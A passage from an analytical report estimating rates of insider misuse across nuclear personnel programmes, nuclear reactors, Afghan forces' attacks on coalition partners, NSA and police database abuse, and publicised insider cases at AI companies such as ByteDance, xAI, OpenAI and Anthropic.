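
Bunn and Sagan cite a survey in which few nuclear security experts considered a conspiracy of several insiders even somewhat credible. It is unclear how common such conspiracies are. The guide cites a database in which about 10% of crimes at guarded, non-nuclear facilities involved conspiracies, but Bunn told the panel that conspirators commit the overwhelming majority of thefts from heavily guarded facilities. The two claims may cover different sets of crimes. The frequency of conspiracies matters because a rule that requires two people to act together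 offers little protection if both are involved.

Bunn and Sagan picked these examples, all of them failures, for their lessons. The examples are a good list of ways an organisation can overlook an insider, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

The US Department of Defense created the Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) describes how it worked. Candidates had to pass a security investigation, a review of their health and behaviour, and an interview with the official responsible for certifying them. Supervisors and medical staff then continued to monitor them. People under stress could ask to step aside temporarily, and officials could suspend people or remove them permanently. Permanent removal, called *decertification*,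 was not meant as a punishment.

The programme still exists. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) reports that everyone selected for it is subject to drug testing, and that some people working in nuclear command and control may also face random lie detector tests.

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, published the programme's figures for 1975 to 1990.

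| Year | Share decertified | Number decertified | People in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4.3% | 5,128 | 119,625 |
| 1976 | 4.3% | 4,966 | 115,855 |
| 1977 | 4.2% | 4,973 | 118,988 |
| 1978 | 5.0% | 5,797 | 116,253 |
| 1979 | 4.8% | 5,712 | 119,198 |
| 1980 | 4.7% | 5,327 | 114,028 |
| 1981 | 4.8% | 5,235 | 109,025 |
| 1982 | 4.9% | 5,210 | 105,288 |
| 1983 | 4.9% | 5,085 | 104,772 |
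| 1984 | 3.6% | 3,766 | 103,832 |
| 1985 | 3.2% | 3,293 | 101,598 |
| 1986 | 2.6% | 2,531 | 97,693 |
| 1987 | 2.7% | 2,524 | 94,321 |
| 1988 | 2.8% | 2,294 | 82,736 |
| 1989 | 3.1% | 2,392 | 76,588 |
| 1990 | 2.9% | 1,900 | 66,510 |

Officials removed 66,133 people in about 1.65 million person-years, or 4% a year. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the removals. Another 20% were for mental, physical or character traits, and 16% were for court martial, serious convictions or contempt for authority. Poor attitude accounted for 15%, alcohol abuse for about 10% and negligence for 8%. Debt was not a separate category, although a directive drafted by 1992 required credit checks. The share removed fell in the 1980s, which Abrams attributes mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981.

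None of these categories records an intention to misuse a weapon. A sergeant who smoked marijuana could be counted under drug abuse whether or not he was planning sabotage, and a saboteur with none of the listed problems would not be counted at all. Treating the 4% as a rate of dangerous insiders would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. The figures also depend on how strict the rules are and how hard officials look for violations.

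Abrams infers from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. However, 1,900 is the number removed over the whole year. If each had been unreliable for six months before removal, about 950 unreliable people would have been serving at any one time. Many of those removed had done nothing that implied instability. But the figure also leaves out unstable people whom nobody noticed.

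Abrams also describes a series of deaths linked to Bangor, a submarine base in Washington state. Between July 1989 and January 1990, three men who he says were certified under the programme killed seven people, though none used a nuclear weapon. Another certified serviceman shot himself in a guard tower in January 1989. GAO reports that colleagues had heard him talk about suicide but thought he was joking. It also reports that colleagues knew one of the killers drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone.

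The killings at Bangor can be used to estimate a rate of murder, but not of nuclear misuse. Abrams chose the base because of the deaths, so its rate of three killers in a year among 1,024 certified staff, or about 290 per 100,000, is not representative of the whole programme. If these three were the only killers among all 76,588 people in the programme in 1989, the rate would be about 4 per 100,000, below the American murder rate of about 9 at the time. Abrams mentions similar breakdowns at other bases, so the true number of killers may have been higher.

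No one in the programme is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority. With no events in 1.65 million person-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per million person-years. At the middle rate for airline pilots, 0.6 per million, the expected number of events would have been one, with a 37% chance of none. The record is therefore compatible with staff who were as dangerous as airline pilots. Staff also had much less opportunity to act alone, because even those in the most sensitive positions needed others to launch or use a weapon.

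### What 20,000 reactor-years can rule out

World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* reports over 20,000 reactor-years of commercial nuclear power experience. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a consistent figure of more than 19,000 by the end of 2021. About 440 reactors running since then would have brought the total to roughly 21,000 by late 2026.

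No insider act has caused mass casualties in 20,000 reactor-years, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists 443 operable reactors. At the upper limit, they would have 0.066 such events a year, or one about every 15 years. The German nuclear safety organisation GRS cites an official count of 415 reactors in operation, for which the upper limit would be one event every 16 years.

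An upper limit of one event every 15 years is compatible with the industry's record of none in about 70 years. The world had few reactors in the early decades, so all that experience equals only about 45 years of operating today's reactors. At the upper limit, three events would be expected over that time, and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. Adding half an event to the observed count of zero gives a best guess of one event every 90 years.

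The World Nuclear Association counts two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, a rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. The upper limit on the rate of insider attacks is higher, so the clean record alone does not rule out that deliberate disasters will be more frequent than major accidents have been.

The upper limit on the rate per person depends on how many workers at each reactor could cause such a disaster. The numbers of workers below are assumptions, because plants do not publish them. The last column shows the chance of seeing no such disaster if these workers misused their access at the middle rate for pilots.

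| People per reactor with enough reach | Person-years | Upper limit per million person-years | Chance of no event at the pilots' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 14 million | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 50 | 1 million | 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 30 | 94% |

The absence of a mass-casualty event would be strong evidence that nuclear workers are less dangerous than pilots if all 700 workers at a typical reactor could cause one, but almost no evidence if only five could. Most probably could not, because safety systems and colleagues limit what one person can do. The record may therefore be due more to the design of the plants than to the character of the staff, so one cannot assume the same rate among staff who use a system without similar protections.

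### What near misses add

Bunn and Sagan cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that found 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at American reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. The country had about 450 reactor-years of operation in that period, or roughly 1,000 reactor-years counting reactors under construction. Using the larger total, the rate is about 3 acts per 100 reactor-years, 200 times the upper limit for disasters. Some of the 32 may have been accidents, but nuclear plants have clearly employed people willing to damage them.

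Counting these acts does not lower the upper limit on the risk of a disaster. None of the 32 became one, so the rule of three puts the share that would do so at no more than 3/32, or about 9%. Multiplying that share by the rate of damaging acts, 32 per 1,000 reactor-years, gives a limit of 3 disasters per 1,000 reactor-years. The rule of three gives the same limit for 1,000 reactor-years without a disaster. Finding more damaging acts would not change this limit, because it would raise their estimated rate and lower the limit on the share that become disasters by the same factor.

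Near misses can lower the upper limit only with separate evidence of how likely they are to escalate. If engineers could show that only one damaging act in 1,000 would cause a disaster, the estimated rate would be about 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a fifth of the limit from the worldwide record. But that share also depends on motive, because a saboteur who wanted to release radiation would choose different targets from one who wanted to stop a turbine.

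The known motives suggest that many of these incidents were not failed attempts at mass killing. Wilkinson timed his bombs to avoid casualties. Oleg Savchuk, a worker at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, allegedly put a virus into its control system to draw attention to poor security and earn a reward. In 2012 an internal investigation at the San Onofre plant in California found evidence of possible tampering with an emergency generator while the plant was shut down. Bunn and Sagan think the person responsible wanted to send management a message.

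A complete list of such incidents would help planners estimate how many insiders are willing to cause damage and what they want. In 2014 Bunn and Sagan found that nuclear operators routinely shared reports of safety incidents but had no comparable practice for security incidents.

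## Afghan soldiers and police who attacked their coalition partners

Terrorists have rarely recruited anyone inside a nuclear plant, but the Taliban had many more people to approach. By 2012 Afghanistan had more than 300,000 soldiers and police, many of whom worked beside the American-led coalition that was training them. On 13 October 2012 an employee of the Afghan intelligence service carried out a suicide attack at one of its offices in Kandahar province, killing an American soldier, a US State Department employee and four Afghans. Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012) reports that he had worked for the service for eight years and had moved his wife and children to Pakistan the week before.

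Soldiers called such attacks *green-on-blue*, after the map colours for local and friendly forces. Most attackers used rifles or other small arms, which limited the harm each could do, and the average attack in 2012 killed 1.4 coalition personnel. But there were enough attacks to show how the rate rose and fell from year to year, while air crashes are too few to show such changes.

### A rate that rose tenfold in four years

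The Long War Journal, a website that tracks the war, compiled its list of attacks mainly from coalition press releases and news reports. Shortland, Nader and colleagues searched more widely and found 112 attacks between May 2007 and October 2013 (*Murder on Maneuver*, 2018). Yearly totals for that larger list come from UMass Lowell. Figures for the size of the Afghan forces come from *Dress Like Allies, Kill Like Enemies* (Ahmad, 2017), a report for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The rates below use the Long War Journal's shorter list.

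| Year | Attacks | Coalition deaths | Attacks on the larger list | Afghan personnel | Attacks per 100,000 Afghan personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 147,910 | 1.4 |
| 2009 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 191,000 | 2.6 |
| 2010 | 5 | 16 | 15 | 270,000 | 1.9 |
| 2011 | 16 | 35 | 22 | 323,410 | 4.9 |
| 2012 | 44 | 61 | 48 | 327,037 | 13.5 |
| 2013 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 338,153 | 3.8 |
| 2014 | 4 | 4 | | 350,000 | 1.1 |

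The 2012 rate is 135 attacks per million person-years (95% interval 98 to 181), more than 200 times the middle rate for airline pilots. But the severity thresholds are very different: most of these attacks would not count if the threshold were the death toll of an air crash. IRE's *Portrait of an Afghan Assassin* (2013) reports 64 deaths from the 48 attacks in the higher count, or 16% of the coalition's combat deaths in 2012.

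The interval is too narrow, because the attacks were not independent. The Washington Times (2012) reported 12 in August alone. At a steady average of four a month, a month with that many would come about once in 90 years. Ahmad notes that more than 15 of the 2012 attacks happened within 48 hours of another; random timing would produce about nine. One attack may have inspired the next, but he found no conclusive evidence of this, and a shared provocation could also cause attacks to cluster. After policemen killed four coalition soldiers in Zabul province that September, the Taliban said they were retaliating for an American-made film that mocked the Prophet Muhammad.

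The rate also depends on who counts as an attacker. Shortland and colleagues identified 153 attackers in the 112 attacks they studied. At that ratio, the 48 attacks of 2012 involved about 66 people, or 2 in every 10,000 Afghan personnel. However, both lists include impostors in Afghan uniforms, who are outsiders under the definition used for pilots and scientists. A Taliban member who enlists is an insider, because his job gives him access even if he took it in order to attack.

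Both lists miss some attacks. The coalition generally did not announce attacks that caused no casualties, and it classified the total. Missing attacks matter more for the early years, when the two lists differ most. On the larger list, the rate rose sevenfold between 2008 and 2012 rather than tenfold. The denominator includes too many people, since many Afghan soldiers and police had little contact with foreigners. If only a third worked with foreigners regularly, the rate among that third was three times as high.

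### Taliban plot or personal quarrel?

Commanders wanted to know why Afghans were attacking their partners because each explanation called for a different response. Stricter recruitment might keep out *infiltrators*, who joined in order to attack. It would do little about *co-option*, in which the Taliban persuaded, paid or threatened someone already serving, and it would not help if the usual cause was a soldier's anger at the foreigners he worked with.

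NATO commanders at first attributed about 90% of the attacks to cultural differences and personal enmity. In May 2012 General John Allen, who led the coalition, said Taliban infiltrators had carried out about half. By August he attributed about a quarter to infiltration and coercion combined. The Afghan government blamed foreign spy agencies, and the Taliban routinely claimed responsibility for the attacks.

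Ahmad attributes at least 25% of 102 attacks to Taliban infiltration, influence or impersonation, 14% to co-option and more than 40% to personal motives. About a fifth are unexplained, so the Taliban's share could be anywhere from 39% to about 60%, and the share due to personal motives could be anywhere from about 40% to about 60%. Either cause could therefore have been more common, though Ahmad argues that cultural friction lay behind the attacks.

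In 2011, Jeffrey Bordin studied relations between the two forces for the US Army and asked Afghan soldiers what angered them about Americans. They mentioned night raids, civilian deaths, searches of women's rooms, public insults and convoys that blocked traffic. The answers show that grievances were widespread, so they are a poor explanation for why only about one person in 5,000 attacked, even in 2012.

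Marc Sageman interviewed detained attackers and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Shortland and colleagues, he found that none of 49 attacks came from a personal confrontation and that insurgents had co-opted only seven of the attackers. Most fired at strangers, out of anger on behalf of Afghans or Muslims in general. But he could interview only attackers captured alive, and a prisoner may prefer to describe a killing as a protest rather than as the result of a quarrel or a Taliban order. Some attacks clearly began with a quarrel. In October 2013, after Sageman's study, an Afghan soldier wounded two NATO troops in an argument over a confiscated laptop, and the Taliban denied involvement.

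News reports are not enough to establish whether attackers usually knew their victims. Shortland and colleagues recorded an attacker and victim as strangers only if a source explicitly said they were, and reporters seldom mention this. The researchers were right not to assume it when sources didn't say, but their rule makes attacks on strangers look rarer than they were.

An attack also may not fit a single category. An Afghan soldier who killed a Slovak at Kandahar airfield in July 2013 escaped from custody with his supervisor's help, and the Taliban said both men had joined them. The soldier may have been working for the Taliban all along, or he may have joined only because he needed somewhere to hide. Coalition analysts later linked roughly half of the 2012 attacks to insurgents, but in a third of those cases the attacker had made contact with them only after the attack. Without those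 cases, the insurgents' share falls to roughly a third.

Grievances alone do not explain why the attacks surged when they did, because Afghan soldiers had complained about raids and insults for years. Shortland and colleagues also tested whether attacks followed civilian deaths and injuries caused by the coalition. They compared each region month by month and found no significant relationship once they allowed for other factors. Their test would miss a soldier who attacked three months later or who was reacting to an airstrike in another region.

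The Taliban's recruitment drive fits the timing better. In August 2012 their leader, Mullah Omar, claimed that his men had infiltrated the Afghan forces under a plan issued the year before, and said a new department was encouraging defections across the country. He had good reason to exaggerate. But his public praise and the promise of refuge could also have encouraged angry soldiers who had never met a recruiter, so the recruitment drive and personal grievances may often have contributed to the same attack.

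### What commanders changed

The Afghan authorities introduced an eight-step vetting process that included criminal checks, drug tests, biometric records and references from local elders. They removed or detained hundreds of suspects and placed intelligence agents in army units. American forces halted training for more than 2,000 recruits to the Afghan Local Police and asked village leaders to vouch for existing members. Ahmad considers this village defence force the easiest route for infiltrators.

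Recruits could forge identity cards or bribe screeners, and the Taliban could intimidate elders. Entry checks would also have done little to stop the intelligence employee in Kandahar, unless he already intended the attack when he joined eight years earlier.

To protect their troops, coalition commanders also assigned armed "guardian angels" to watch over soldiers working with Afghans, ordered all coalition troops to carry a loaded weapon, and temporarily suspended joint operations with smaller Afghan units. Some trainers gave police recruits wooden rifles. Both armies received booklets on the other's customs, and Afghan officers explained to their men that foreigners who asked about their wives meant no insult.

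### Better protection or fewer targets?

Attacks fell to roughly four a month after August 2012, according to The Washington Times. This is weak evidence that the new security measures worked, because August had unusually many attacks and the next month would probably have been quieter anyway. The lower total for 2013 is more informative, but the coalition was also shrinking. International Business Times' *Green-On-Blue Attack* attributes the decline to both the security measures and the smaller number of American troops.

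In *Murder on Maneuver*, Shortland and colleagues report that an attack was more likely where more coalition troops were present. Dividing the number of attacks by the number of coalition personnel shows how much of the decline in attacks the fall in troop numbers can explain. The ranges in the table below reflect Ahmad's higher counts for 2014 to 2016.

| Year | Coalition personnel | Attacks per 100,000 coalition personnel | Attacks on Afghan forces | All insider attacks per 100,000 Afghan personnel |
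|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 130,313 | 12 | 20 | 11 |
| 2012 | 102,508 | 43 | 29 | 22 |
| 2013 | 84,271 | 15 | 33 | 14 |
| 2014 | 28,360 | 14 to 25 | 27 | 9 to 10 |
| 2015 | 12,905 | 15 to 39 | 69 | 20 to 21 |
| 2016 | 13,332 | 15 to 23 | 56 | 16 to 17 |

If attacks had fallen only in proportion to coalition troop numbers, there would have been about 36 in 2013, but there were 13. If attacks were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. Attacks clustered, so that figure understates the probability, but leaving out August 2012 still gives an expected total of about 30. Troop withdrawals therefore explain only a small part of the fall between 2012 and 2013, when most of the decline happened.

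Troop withdrawals could explain the entire decline from 2013 to 2016. Over that period, the risk to each coalition soldier stayed almost flat by the Long War Journal's count and rose by Ahmad's. The 2014 figures are the least reliable, because Ahmad's troop total for the whole coalition is lower than the 32,000 American soldiers that International Business Times reports for the start of that year. He probably used a troop count from later in the year, which would make the risk per soldier look too high.

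In 2013 attacks on the coalition fell by 70%, but attacks on Afghan forces rose slightly, from 29 to 33. Better vetting should have protected Afghan soldiers as well, while guardian angels and loaded weapons protected only foreigners. The difference suggests that attacks on the coalition fell because it became harder to attack, not because fewer Afghan soldiers and police were willing to attack someone.

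By 2015 the combined rate was almost back at its 2012 level, and the main victims were Afghans. Ahmad reports that infiltrators who found it hard to reach NATO personnel killed Afghan troops instead. However, he compiled these figures from public sources, which may have missed more attacks in earlier years than in later ones. Afghan forces were also doing most of the fighting by 2015.

It is unclear how much of the decline in attacks was due to the guards. Suspending joint patrols also reduced exposure, and by 2013 the coalition was handing operations over to Afghan units, so each foreign soldier probably spent less time with them. The number of attacks per hour of joint work would separate the effect of better protection from that of less contact, but the hours the two forces spent together cannot be worked out from troop numbers.

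### Fort Hood and the Washington Navy Yard

Insiders also carried out attacks at military bases in the United States, which had the same mix of armed staff and trusted access but no insurgency around them. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009. Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a valid pass, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013.

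Roughly 3 million active troops, reservists, civilian staff and contractors had routine access to American military sites in those years, though this estimate could be wrong by a third. That gives about 30 million person-years from 2005 to 2014. Two shootings in that period had at least ten victims, a rate of 0.07 per million person-years, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.24. The rate covers all sites because counting only the staff of the two bases would repeat the mistake of choosing a workplace because of its killings, and would make the rate far higher.

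The Afghan rate for 2012 is about 2,000 times the American rate, but much of that gap comes from the threshold of ten deaths. If we compare deaths per person-year instead, the ratio falls to about 200. That is still too high, because the American figure leaves out shootings with fewer than ten deaths. It also leaves out the US sergeant who killed 16 Afghan villagers in 2012, because he did not kill them on an American base.

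Hasan's motive was also more closely tied to the war than Alexis's. Hasan shot soldiers who were preparing to deploy, shortly before he was due to go to Afghanistan himself. Alexis believed that electromagnetic waves were controlling him, a delusion that could also have led to killings in peacetime. An army at war should therefore expect some insider attacks unrelated to the conflict, as well as those the conflict provokes.

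### Why there is no single human base rate

If a small, fixed share of people turned on those around them wherever they worked, a planner could measure that share in one profession and apply it to another. The gap between Afghan and American forces does not refute the idea of a fixed share, because the two armies recruited different people and Afghanistan expanded its forces in a hurry.

The changes within the Afghan forces are harder to reconcile with it. The forces grew by only 1% between 2011 and 2012, while the rate of attacks on the coalition nearly tripled. A year later the rate had fallen by more than two-thirds. Many soldiers deserted and had to be replaced, but the replacements are unlikely to have varied so much in how dangerous they were from one year to the next. The Taliban's recruitment, the soldiers' view of their foreign partners and the ease of reaching a target could all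 change that quickly.

In a group of a thousand people, the 2008 rate implies one attack every 74 years, and the 2012 rate one every seven and a half. The usual interval assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't account for such a change. A commander who applied the 2008–2010 rate to the larger force of 2012 would have expected six or seven attacks, with an interval from about 3 to 11, but there were 44.

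## Smaller abuses: surveillance databases and AI companies

Outside Afghanistan, each rate given so far is based on a handful of events, because few insiders commit such serious acts. Counting less serious abuses adds many more cases. Intelligence analysts and police officers can look up almost anyone, and some have looked up their wives, lovers and neighbours. An improper search takes seconds and rarely injures anybody, so these cases show how people use their access when misuse is easy and seems harmless to them.

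### Twelve cases at the National Security Agency

In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, about intentional misuse of its surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with summaries of 12 substantiated cases since January 2003. It also had two investigations open and was reviewing another allegation.

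Eight of the 12 cases involved a spouse, lover or former lover. One woman suspected an affair after finding a foreign number in her husband's phone. She had the system collect calls on that number, and it recorded her husband. A serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and later said he had wanted to practise. A civilian posted abroad targeted the phones of nine women between about 1998 and 2003 and listened to their conversations. Other people had motives closer to their work, such as a serviceman who searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language.

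All 12 people had legitimate access to the system and used it on purpose, so they are insiders who deliberately misused it, provided that invading privacy counts as harm. The summaries contain no mention of physical injury.

Five cases came to light because the person admitted the misuse or took a lie detector test. Audits of search records uncovered four. Another was discovered after a woman told a government employee that she suspected her lover was listening to her calls. The letter does not explain how the agency discovered the remaining two. The Center for Public Integrity counted two cases discovered by an audit or other internal check, but the inspector general's summaries mention an audit in four cases.

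An audit caught the serviceman within four days of his search for his former girlfriend. An employee who looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 went unnoticed until 2011, when he reported it himself before a lie detector test. The inspector general does not say that audits found any of the seven cases involving civilians posted abroad.

Audits found at most half of the 12 cases, even if they uncovered the two unexplained ones. Their true success rate was probably lower, because they also missed any misuse that nobody has discovered, though they might eventually have caught some of the people who confessed. Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, described the total as "essentially, one per year". *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows* points out that managers may have missed many more cases.

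Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them, much as hospitals let suspected nurses leave quietly. The Associated Press's *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) says this happened in nearly every case, but the three military members all lost rank or access. According to the blog emptywheel (2013), the Department of Justice had not prosecuted anyone.

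The NSA has not published how many people could search these systems, so any rate of misuse depends on an assumed number. The agency's own workforce would be the wrong denominator, because emptywheel found that half of the 12 appeared to work for other agencies. If 30,000 people had access at any given time, they accumulated about 320,000 person-years by September 2013, and the recorded rate was 37 per million person-years (95% interval 19 to 65). If only 10,000 had access, the rate was three times as high.

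The numerator of 12 also leaves out Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked classified documents in 2013, because Grassley had asked about misuse of surveillance powers, not leaks. Later disclosures don't extend the series. EPIC's *NSA Inspector General Issues First Unclassified Report* (2018) describes improper searches of data about Americans, but an improper search can be a mistake, so they cannot simply be added to the 12.

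### Police officers who looked people up

American police databases hold criminal histories, addresses and vehicle records, and far more people can search them than can use the NSA's systems. Gurman and Tucker (2016), in *Across US, police officers misuse confidential information*, investigated how often officers searched these databases for private reasons. The people officers looked up included romantic partners, business associates, neighbours and journalists.

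The Associated Press reported that police officers and other employees lost their jobs, resigned or were suspended over database misuse more than 325 times between 2013 and 2015. ABA Journal's *How often do cops access databases for wrong purpose?* reports another 250 instances of reprimands, counselling or lesser discipline. The harm in most such cases is a loss of privacy, but the Associated Press' *A look at police abuse of confidential databases nationwide* reports that some officers used what they found to stalk or harass people, or tampered with criminal cases.

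These figures come from disciplinary records, so they include only misuse that an employer noticed and punished. People who are looked up usually have no way of knowing, so they cannot complain. No agency tracks the problem nationally. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the reporters asked for records from all 50 states and about three dozen large cities, so the figures omit thousands of smaller police forces.

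Nobody has published a matching count of the people with access. State and local police forces employed roughly a million people at the time, including civilians. If they all had access, and the figures cover three full years, there were 575 punishments in 3 million person-years, or about 190 per million person-years. At that rate, a police force with a thousand employees would punish someone for this about once every five years. The true rate of misuse must be higher, because the reporters' figures leave out most police forces and every improper search that nobody noticed.

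### Tampering at ByteDance and xAI

AI companies also have insiders who can do damage that most employees elsewhere could not, and a few cases have become public since 2024.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024. According to TechNode (2024), the company said he had tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. It is unclear how ByteDance discovered the tampering.

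The extent of the damage is also uncertain. ByteDance said that Tian had disrupted research in one team but not its official projects. According to Firstpost, the company called rumours of millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated". Yet it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that suing an intern is unusual, particularly for so much. A company has reason to play down its losses in public and emphasise them in court, so neither its statements nor the sum it claimed is a reliable measure of the damage. A Beijing court accepted the case in November 2024, but no judgment appears to have been published.

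xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed unauthorised changes for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. Both changes were to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that shape all of a chatbot's answers. In February 2025 the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users noticed, and xAI reversed the change. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. If so, the employee broke the rules but did not intend harm.

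Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reports dozens of such replies. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that the change had circumvented the usual code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

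According to Newsday (2025), an xAI employee made the May change to Grok's prompt. The company did not name the person or explain the motive, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not say what happened to whoever was involved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether one person acted alone or a manager knew. xAI also had an interest in blaming an individual for an embarrassing failure, but its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests that an employee was responsible.

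Users could catch both changes quickly because Grok answers in public. They would have been much less likely to notice tampering inside an unfinished research project like the one at ByteDance.

### Three cases from 2026

Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The employee had access to the information through work and apparently wanted to make money, at the expense of other traders. OpenAI established the misuse through an internal investigation but did not name the employee or describe the trades.

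In April 2026, a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because it could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that they got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they used the credentials of one group member, who worked as an Anthropic contractor, and information from a data leak at another company. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

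The contractor may have been an insider, but only if the job included permission to use Mythos. The other users were not insiders. Fortune (2026) reports that the group had to guess where the model was located, which suggests that the contractor's permission may have covered only other systems. No harm is known to have resulted. The case is therefore an unauthorised use of a contractor's access, and what is known so far falls short of deliberate misuse.

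The case is still informative about detection. The group was using the model regularly when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, and Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that security at leading AI companies is roughly at a level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. If that estimate is right, the weak point may have been the contractor, whose systems Anthropic does not run.

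The most serious allegation is that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Staff found it on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had joined the company in July 2025. Security footage showed him near the room on several dates. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television, according to the Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

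OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copied them could run it elsewhere. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly intercepting conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage.

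Alfozan's job gave him access to the building, but according to the complaint he had no authority to enter the room. If the allegation is true, he is a borderline case, like the Air Botswana captain. He would count as an insider only if the definition is based on employment rather than access to the room.

### Why AI companies have no usable rate

These six cases involve people rather than AI systems acting without authority. No court or regulator has established deliberate misuse in any of them, so the strict count is zero. The middle count is three: the ByteDance intern, the Grok change in May and the OpenAI trader. Adding the February change, the Mythos contractor and the recorder gives a broad count of six.

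The count also depends on how "system" is defined. The trader misused company information and the recorder was meant to capture conversations, so neither case involved misuse of an AI model. Leaving out the trader lowers the middle count to two.

No company is known to have disclosed any of the six cases unprompted. Rumours on social media preceded ByteDance's statement, users exposed both Grok changes, journalists revealed the trading and the Mythos access, and prosecutors unsealed a complaint about the recorder. These companies are among the most closely watched in the industry, so others may have had similar cases that received no attention.

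The number of people with access is also unclear. Companies rarely publish how many people can change a model's instructions, copy its weights or use it without safeguards, and the Mythos case shows that the count should include contractors. The workforce also changes quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, five of them within a year. With such turnover, many more people have access over several years than on any one day, which matters if the danger comes mainly from a few people who arrive with bad intentions.

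If between 10,000 and 50,000 people had relevant access over the two and a half years from mid-2024, they accumulated 25,000 to 125,000 person-years. The middle count of three cases then gives a rate of 24 to 120 per million person-years, and allowing for chance widens the range to between 5 and 350. Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes that every case became public and because the period starts with the first known case.

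None of these insiders is known to have killed anyone through an AI system. By the rule of three, the rate of such acts could still be as high as 24 to 120 per million person-years, 40 to 200 times the middle rate for airline pilots. The absence of known deaths so far therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI staff are safer than pilots.

### What a lower threshold does to the rate

| Least harm counted | Group | Recorded rate per million person-years |
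|---|---|---|
| An improper search that an employer punished | American police staff | about 190 |
| An improper search confirmed by investigators | People with access to NSA systems | about 37, if there were 30,000 |
| Two murders | British doctors and nurses | 0.24 |
| Ten deaths | People with access to American military sites | 0.07 |
| Twenty deaths | Airline pilots, middle count | 0.6 |

The police rate is about 300 times the pilots' rate, but the threshold accounts for only part of the difference. A police officer can make an improper search on any shift and expect to keep working, while a pilot who crashes an airliner almost certainly dies. The groups also differ in how thoroughly each event is investigated. Nor does the rate fall steadily as the threshold rises, since pilots have a higher rate than people at military sites even though the pilots' threshold requires more deaths. A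 planner therefore cannot extrapolate from these rates to acts that would kill thousands.

Comparing minor and grave acts within a single industry would not solve the problem. Many people who damaged nuclear plants probably never wanted a disaster, just as most people who spy on a girlfriend don't want to kill her.

### Does minor abuse predict grave abuse?

If minor abuse often led to grave abuse, employers could use audits to find future killers early. Some cases seem to show such a link, including that of Gilberto Valle, though nobody knows whether he would ever have attacked anyone. Valle, a New York police officer, went online to discuss kidnapping and eating women, and improperly looked up information in a police database. A jury convicted him of conspiring to kidnap, but a judge threw out that verdict. The Associated Press reports that an appeal court later reversed his computer-crime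 conviction as well.

Harold Shipman's case is a reason not to assume that the lesser offence comes first. By the inquiry's final estimate, he had been killing patients for about four years when his practice dismissed him over pethidine.

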